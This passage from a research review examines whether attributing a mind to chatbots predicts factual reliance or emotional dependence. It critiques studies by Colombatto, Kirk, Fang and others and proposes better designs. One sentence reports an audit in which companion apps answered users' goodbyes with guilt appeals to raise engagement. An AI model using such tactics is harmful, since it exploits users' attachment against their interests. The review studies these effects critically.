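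The youngest group trusted the system less but was not more careful about every topic. They were more likely to check its cooking answers against another source, whereas participants aged 58 to 78 were more likely to check its answers about medication and health disorders. Checking is a closer measure of reliance than accuracy ratings are, provided that researchers record what people do instead of asking what they would do.

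A higher accuracy rating shows overtrust only if the answers are worse than people think. The rating also doesn't show what the voice changed, because hearing a system speak could make it seem more intelligent, more emotional or just better made, and any of these could raise people's opinion of its answers.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, separated some of these possibilities. They had 115 people, mostly students, hold more than 2,000 short conversations with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, instructions to the model varied its warmth and competence. For the rest, the instructions varied how much it expressed shared feelings with the user and how well it showed that it understood the user's state of mind. Participants rated each version from 1 to 7.

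| Change from the lowest level to the highest | Perceived human-likeness | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.3 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.5 | No significant change |
| Understanding the user's state of mind | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Competence greatly increased trust in the chatbot without making it seem significantly more human. The chatbot seemed more human when it expressed shared feelings, but people did not trust it more. They did trust it more when it showed that it understood the user's state of mind, possibly because they also rated it as more competent.

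These results fit the pattern that Colombatto and colleagues found in people's decisions, but they come entirely from ratings. They also don't show overtrust. A chatbot told to be incompetent gives worse answers, so people were right to trust it less.

### When people can act on their trust

Two larger projects measured behaviour as well as ratings. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) extended the survey of 470 adults who had rated language models on 40 capacities. It used three videos, which presented the models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that might genuinely connect with people. Those who watched the companion video rated the models higher than the other groups did on both cognitive capacities (5.0 compared with 4.5 out of 7) and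 emotional ones (2.1 compared with 1.6).

Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to 452 new people and no video to another 152. All 604 answered eight difficult questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with the help of an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Independently of that, half contained a contradiction, such as saying that food takes about 7 seconds and later that it spends around 30 seconds in the oesophagus.

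The companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities, but it did not noticeably change how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

This result counts against a large effect of mind attribution on reliance but cannot rule out a small one. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. They estimated that one extra point on the 7-point scale went with a rise in agreement from about 75% to about 78%. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by only half a point, so even if the whole relationship were causal, the video should have increased agreement by about 1.5 percentage points, which is far too little to detect with about 150 people per group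 answering eight questions each.

The same analysis found no evidence that attributing emotional capacities predicted agreement. Chen and colleagues' findings on intelligence match those of Colombatto and colleagues, but only the latter found that people who attributed more feeling to the system relied on it less.

Agreement is behaviour, but it is a weaker measure of reliance than switching answers because participants did not answer before they saw Theta's response. Someone who already thought that food takes 30 seconds would agree with Theta's wrong answer without relying on it. This may have happened often, since participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its correct ones. The researchers suggest that participants already held mistaken beliefs.

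The machine video made people more cautious about contradictions. Among all participants, agreement was 85% when Theta's response was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement with contradictory responses was 57%. This extra caution did not help people find the correct answer, because contradictory responses in this task were right as often as consistent ones.

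The other project measured trust with money. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o about everyday topics. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, and was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and wrote in a neutral, factual style. People then played a trust game, in which a player typically decides how much money to give a partner who may not return it.

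People rated the most human-like version about 0.4 points more human on a 5-point scale than the least human-like one, but they entrusted both with almost exactly the same amount of money. About 600 people used each version, enough to rule out an average difference in the amount entrusted of more than about a ninth of a standard deviation.

The experiment mostly tested the effect of a human-like style, because the design did not significantly change how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed. It is therefore weak evidence about whether attributing a mind to a chatbot increases trust. In the researchers' earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated a similar chatbot as conscious. But when they explained what had made it seem human or not, they mentioned the flow of conversation and the speed of its replies, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

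The results also varied between countries. Brazilians *said* they trusted the human-like chatbot more, while Japanese participants said they trusted one human-like version less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues see this as evidence against a single rule for all users. They may be right, but these comparisons were exploratory. Six countries, three human-like versions and, say, five outcomes would make 90 comparisons, of which four or five would be statistically significant by chance.

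The trust game is also a limited measure of overtrust because it tests whether people expect a partner to be fair with money. A person could be generous to a chatbot while doubting everything it says about medicine. In the researchers' data, people who anthropomorphised the chatbot more also tended to trust it more but, as in Colombatto and colleagues' study, that association does not show that the attribution caused the trust.

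### Implicit attitudes to automation

In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) gave people an Implicit Association Test (IAT) about automation and found that scores were related to how much people trusted an automated aid in a screening task. They concluded that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and that researchers may need both implicit and explicit measures to understand that trust.

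That IAT measured whether people like automation, not whether they attribute a mind to it. An IAT also does not fully support the conclusion about what users can report, because people can often predict their own scores. Merritt and colleagues suggest that changing implicit attitudes might help correct users' level of trust, but Forscher and colleagues later found that changes in implicit scores did not explain changes in behaviour.

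Other implicit tests in this field also measure liking. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, measured 53 people's attitudes to robots implicitly and explicitly, and found a weak negative correlation between the two measures. With so few people, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) adapted an IAT to measure how people evaluate two remotely piloted robots.

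None of these studies measured both implicit mind attribution and reliance. No published timed test seems to measure whether people associate chatbots with thinking or feeling, so a chatbot study that measured both would be the first. It would also have to show that adding the implicit measure improves on a questionnaire's prediction of reliance.

A test for hidden attributions of mind may not predict who defers to an AI's factual advice. Users openly rate ChatGPT as fairly intelligent, so a hidden attribution would more likely be about feeling. Yet people who openly attribute feelings to a chatbot do not seem to follow its factual advice more often. Unless hidden attributions of feeling work differently from stated ones, detecting them would not identify the users most likely to accept a wrong answer.

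Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion could matter more when people want help with relationships or mental health. Of the experiments above, only the one by Kadambi and colleagues bears on this, and it does not support the suggestion. People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot as more human-like than those who discussed biology or history, but did not say they trusted it more. Stated trust may not capture deference, though, since a user who says she trusts a chatbot no more than an encyclopaedia might still be much more reluctant to disagree with the chatbot about her marriage.

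A researcher could describe a dilemma, such as whether to move out of a shared flat after an argument, and ask users both before and after they discuss it with a chatbot what they would do. A change of mind would be a sign of deference but not necessarily of overtrust, because the dilemma has no correct answer. To measure overtrust as well, the researcher could have the chatbot make a mistake that users can check, such as misstating the notice period in a tenancy agreement they have in front of them, and see who plans their move around it.

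## Does attributing a mind to an AI predict emotional reliance on it?

Users who attribute feelings to a chatbot might depend on it more for comfort, even if they are no more likely to take its factual advice, because comfort seems to require someone who cares. Several studies have followed chatbot users for weeks. In some, users who saw the chatbot as more human-like, or more like a friend, were also more attached to it, but the cause of this link is much less clear.

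### Measuring emotional reliance

Most researchers measure emotional reliance with questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, adapted a scale of emotional dependence on other people. Users rate from 1 to 5 how much they need the chatbot and how distressed they feel when separated from it. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, use three signs from addiction research: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, they need more of it to get the same effect, and they feel bad when they stop. The researchers treat attachment separately, as a bond with a partner who seems safe and reliable. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which daily users became more attached to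 a chatbot but not more dependent on it.

Questionnaires miss dependence that users have not noticed or would rather not admit. Scores also tend to bunch near the bottom of the scale, which makes it hard to find out why some users score higher than others. Participants in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 1.45 out of 5 after a week of use.

Usage time is easy to record but doesn't show why people keep using a chatbot. A programmer may use one all day and never miss it at weekends. Companies also design their products to hold people's attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals. These tactics significantly increased engagement.

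Conversations are another source of evidence. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection, requests for support and dependence, so that no person had to read them. This method misses users whose loneliness doesn't show in their messages, such as someone who only asks about recipes. Some of the signs are found in the chatbot's replies, so a warmer model can raise the count even if users behave the same way.

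Researchers can also observe what happens when access ends. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked people each week how sad they were that their conversations were over. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once for the same pay. The 44% who said goodbye had an average sadness of 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36 for those who left.

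People can also say goodbye out of politeness, but politeness alone should not change much in a month, and the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of use as after a single session. This comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month or the single session. People who used the coldest version of the AI also said goodbye fairly often, and 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions.

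### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

Among people who were equally dependent on ChatGPT after the first week, those who used it more were more dependent at the end. People whose daily use was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.10 points higher on the five-point dependence scale. The researchers did not assign how much people used ChatGPT, so heavier use could be a cause of dependence, a result of it, or both.

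Participants also described how they saw ChatGPT. Dependence was higher among those who trusted it more (coefficient 0.13), those who saw it as a friend (0.04) and those who thought it shared their emotions (0.04). Only the last perception comes close to attributing experience to ChatGPT, and its link with dependence was weak. The researchers asked about these perceptions only at the end, so depending on ChatGPT might have led people to describe it more warmly. They also report only the statistically significant results from an exploratory analysis, and some of these could be due to chance.

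Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those randomly assigned to the engaging voice were less dependent than those assigned to text, by 0.11 points. This seems to count against the idea that a more human-like chatbot makes people more dependent. But people with the engaging voice also used ChatGPT for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. A comparison at equal use leaves out any dependence the voice causes by increasing use. Phang and colleagues report that the engaging voice with a free choice of topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

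Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 ordinary ChatGPT users and compared the answers of about 400 with their conversations. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend more often expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it. In this group, a behavioural indicator of mind attribution was therefore associated with self-reported closeness, though the study doesn't show which came first. Most users rarely showed any of these signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations, so we can learn little about the people most at risk from an average over all users.

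### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished rated their chatbot or game three times on 22 items about feeling, consciousness, agency and human likeness. They also rated how much it had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends.

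Users of the chatbot Replika who wanted company more on the first day anthropomorphised it more (a correlation of 0.40), and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger effect on their social lives (0.52). In the researchers' model, anthropomorphism was a mediator, meaning a step through which the desire for company led to the social effects, and it accounted for about 57% of the relationship between them.

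That figure does not show that anthropomorphism caused anything. The researchers randomised who used Replika, but not who wanted company or who saw Replika as human-like. Suppose that people who want company simply enjoy Replika more, and that enjoyment makes them rate it as more human-like and also as more important to their social lives. If enjoyment correlates at 0.5 with the desire for company, 0.8 with anthropomorphism and 0.6 with social impact, and nothing else connects them, the other correlations will be:

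- desire and anthropomorphism: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- desire and impact: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- anthropomorphism and impact: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

A mediation analysis would then estimate the path through anthropomorphism as

0.40 × (0.48 − 0.40 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.17,

which is 57% of 0.30. Anthropomorphism has no effect at all in this example, yet the analysis gives the same percentage as the real study.

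The word-game results are another reason for caution. People who attributed more human qualities to a word game also reported that it had a larger effect on their social lives, and the relationship was about as strong as for Replika (0.31 compared with 0.30). Few people probably formed a bond with a word game, so some participants may just have liked their task or chosen high numbers for everything.

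This analysis also did not use reliance as its outcome. The study's closest measure of reliance was a follow-up four weeks later, when 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika after the study, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing word games.

### Changing the chatbot or its description

To find out whether attributing a mind to an AI causes reliance on it, researchers need to change how much of a mind people attribute to it. Kirk and colleagues came closer to this with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

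The warmer versions of the chatbot raised sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the colder versions. They also raised ratings of how conscious AI assistants *seem* by 11 points, and belief that these assistants *are* conscious or can feel by 5. The chatbot's warmth therefore affected both attachment and the attribution of a mind, but it could have affected each separately, without either causing the other.

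Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest, while belief in AI consciousness rose steadily with warmth. This suggests that belief in the AI's consciousness was not the main cause of attachment. If it were, attachment should have kept rising too, unless the warmest version reduced attachment for some other reason.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotions and personal lives, and the other half to debate UK policy. Their measure of reliance combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice.

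| Change | AI seems conscious | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer instead of colder versions | +11.0 | +2.7 |
| Emotional instead of political topics | +5.4 | +8.6 |

The warmer versions increased reliance about a third as much as emotional topics did. If people relied on the AI only because it seemed conscious, the warmer versions should have increased reliance about twice as much as emotional topics did. Emotional topics must therefore have increased reliance partly in another way, perhaps because someone who has spent a week discussing her divorce has more she wants to come back to.

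Attribution also fell over the month, while attachment rose. Each week, participants rated how connected they felt to the AI, whether it understood them and whether it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling. These ratings fell by 1.7 points a week on average, while sadness at parting rose by 1.9, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

A cleaner method is to keep the chatbot the same and change what people believe about it. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), members of the public spent 15 minutes with a Replika companion called Jackie. Some had first read that Jackie thinks and has a "deep mind and emotion", while others had read that it computes answers without a mind. If people treat chatbots socially only out of habit, the description should make no difference.

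People who had read about Jackie's mind thought it more capable of the kind of companionship that involves feeling present and in tune with them, but no more capable of the kind that involves inspiring or improving them. Both groups were sceptical, and overall ratings for the two kinds averaged only 2.6 and 3.3 out of 7. The description that gave Jackie a mind also gave it a warm personality, so warmth could explain the difference. Finding Jackie a good companion for 15 minutes also doesn't show that a person depends on it. A much better test would give people these descriptions without mentioning warmth, then measure their dependence over several months.

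### Which comes first?

Emotional reliance may lead users to attribute a mind to an AI. For example, a user who tells her chatbot everything for a month may come to feel that there is someone there. Loneliness could also lead to both reliance and attribution. In the 2025 advice-taking study, frequent users of social AI rated ChatGPT as more conscious, which fits any of these explanations.

Kirk and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that using an AI changes what people believe about it. A month with a warmer AI increased belief in AI consciousness, but a single session had no detectable effect a month later. Either one session was not enough or its effect had worn off.

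Researchers who can't assign beliefs or reliance at random can at least measure both repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, found that people felt closer to a model and disclosed more to it as the sessions went on. It doesn't claim that either change caused the other, and it recommends that future studies use cross-lagged statistical models, which test whether one variable predicts later changes in another.

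Suppose mind attribution and reliance correlate at 0.40 in week 1, and reliance in week 1 correlates with reliance in week 4 at 0.70. Even if attribution has no effect, it should correlate with reliance in week 4 at 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, because the users who were already reliant mostly still are. If the correlation is 0.40 instead, early attribution has a standardised effect of

(0.40 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.14

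on later reliance. The researcher would then repeat the calculation with the two reversed. A noisy questionnaire can still mislead, because attribution may pick up some early reliance that the questionnaire missed.

None of the three long trials collected the data needed to test whether attributing a mind to an AI predicts later emotional reliance on it. Fang and colleagues measured dependence weekly but perceptions of the chatbot only at the end. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment weekly but beliefs about consciousness only at the end. Guingrich and Graziano measured anthropomorphism three times but did not measure dependence.

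The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Eyssel and Reich in which people who wrote about a time they had felt lonely anthropomorphised a robot more. In Guingrich and Graziano's own study, loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with anthropomorphising Replika (0.03, margin of error about 0.2). Wanting someone to talk to "right now" did predict anthropomorphising it, so a passing wish for company may matter more than being lonely in general.

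People also differ in how they see chatbots in general. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of AI companions and had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. How users saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one, and the two impressions began to converge from the third week. If a study finds that users who attribute more mind to an AI are also more attached to it, the correlation may therefore reflect a lasting trait that affects both, such as enthusiasm for AI. Comparing weeks when the same user attributes more or less mind to the AI would avoid this problem.

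Each explanation also suggests something to change at random:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution leads to reliance | What users read about the chatbot's mind, with the same replies | Users who read that it has a mind become more dependent |
| Reliance leads to attribution | How often users can turn to the chatbot for comfort | Users with more access later attribute more of a mind to it |
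| Loneliness leads to both | Whether users join a weekly social group | Dependence and attribution both fall |

The last result would be hard to interpret on its own, because loneliness could increase reliance, which could then increase attribution. The researcher would need to check whether attribution fell among users whose reliance had not changed.

### Relying on a chatbot while denying it a mind

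None of these trials included a timed test of attachment to a chatbot, or of whether people associate chatbots with minds. The closest measures were the goodbye task and the automatic checks on conversations, which are both behavioural. A goodbye is better evidence of attachment than of mind attribution. The wording of people's messages could reveal more about mind attribution, since someone who types "I hope this doesn't hurt" is assuming more about the AI than someone who types "thanks, bye". Researchers could look for such messages from participants who had just said that AI feels nothing, and check whether those participants were also sadder to lose it.

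A user might talk to a chatbot every night, panic when it is offline and sincerely say that it has no mind. She could depend on it this much without unconsciously believing that it has one, since people depend on many things without attributing minds to them. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. Typing out her worries may calm her, as writing in a diary would, or she may be playing along with a character.

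Her denial could even be part of why the chatbot appeals to her. Hwang and colleagues point out that companions are always available and that users need not worry about annoying them or being judged. Someone who really believed that a chatbot had feelings might hesitate to message it in the middle of the night with the same complaint as the day before.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, quotes a participant who felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The participant relied on the AI but apparently did not think of it as someone. In Fang and colleagues' trial, heavy use was more strongly associated with dependence when people discussed impersonal topics than when they chose their own, even though impersonal conversations give people little reason to think about the chatbot's feelings.

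A chatbot can also seem conscious to a user who does not believe it is. Kirk and colleagues asked separately whether AI assistants seem conscious and whether they are, and the answers correlated at only about 0.3. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, which they compare to seeing a face in a cloud. A user who knows it is only an impression, and says so on a questionnaire, could still find it comforting every night.

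A hidden attribution of mind is a better explanation for reliance when a user does things for the chatbot's sake. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika users whose dependence involved seeing the chatbot as having needs and emotions they had to look after. Suppose the user who denies that her chatbot has a mind logs in every evening, even when she is tired and has nothing to discuss. As with the user who postponed her upgrade, a researcher could tell her that the program does nothing between her messages, so it cannot wait for her or miss her. If she then starts taking evenings off and cannot explain why, she may have been logging in to keep it company.
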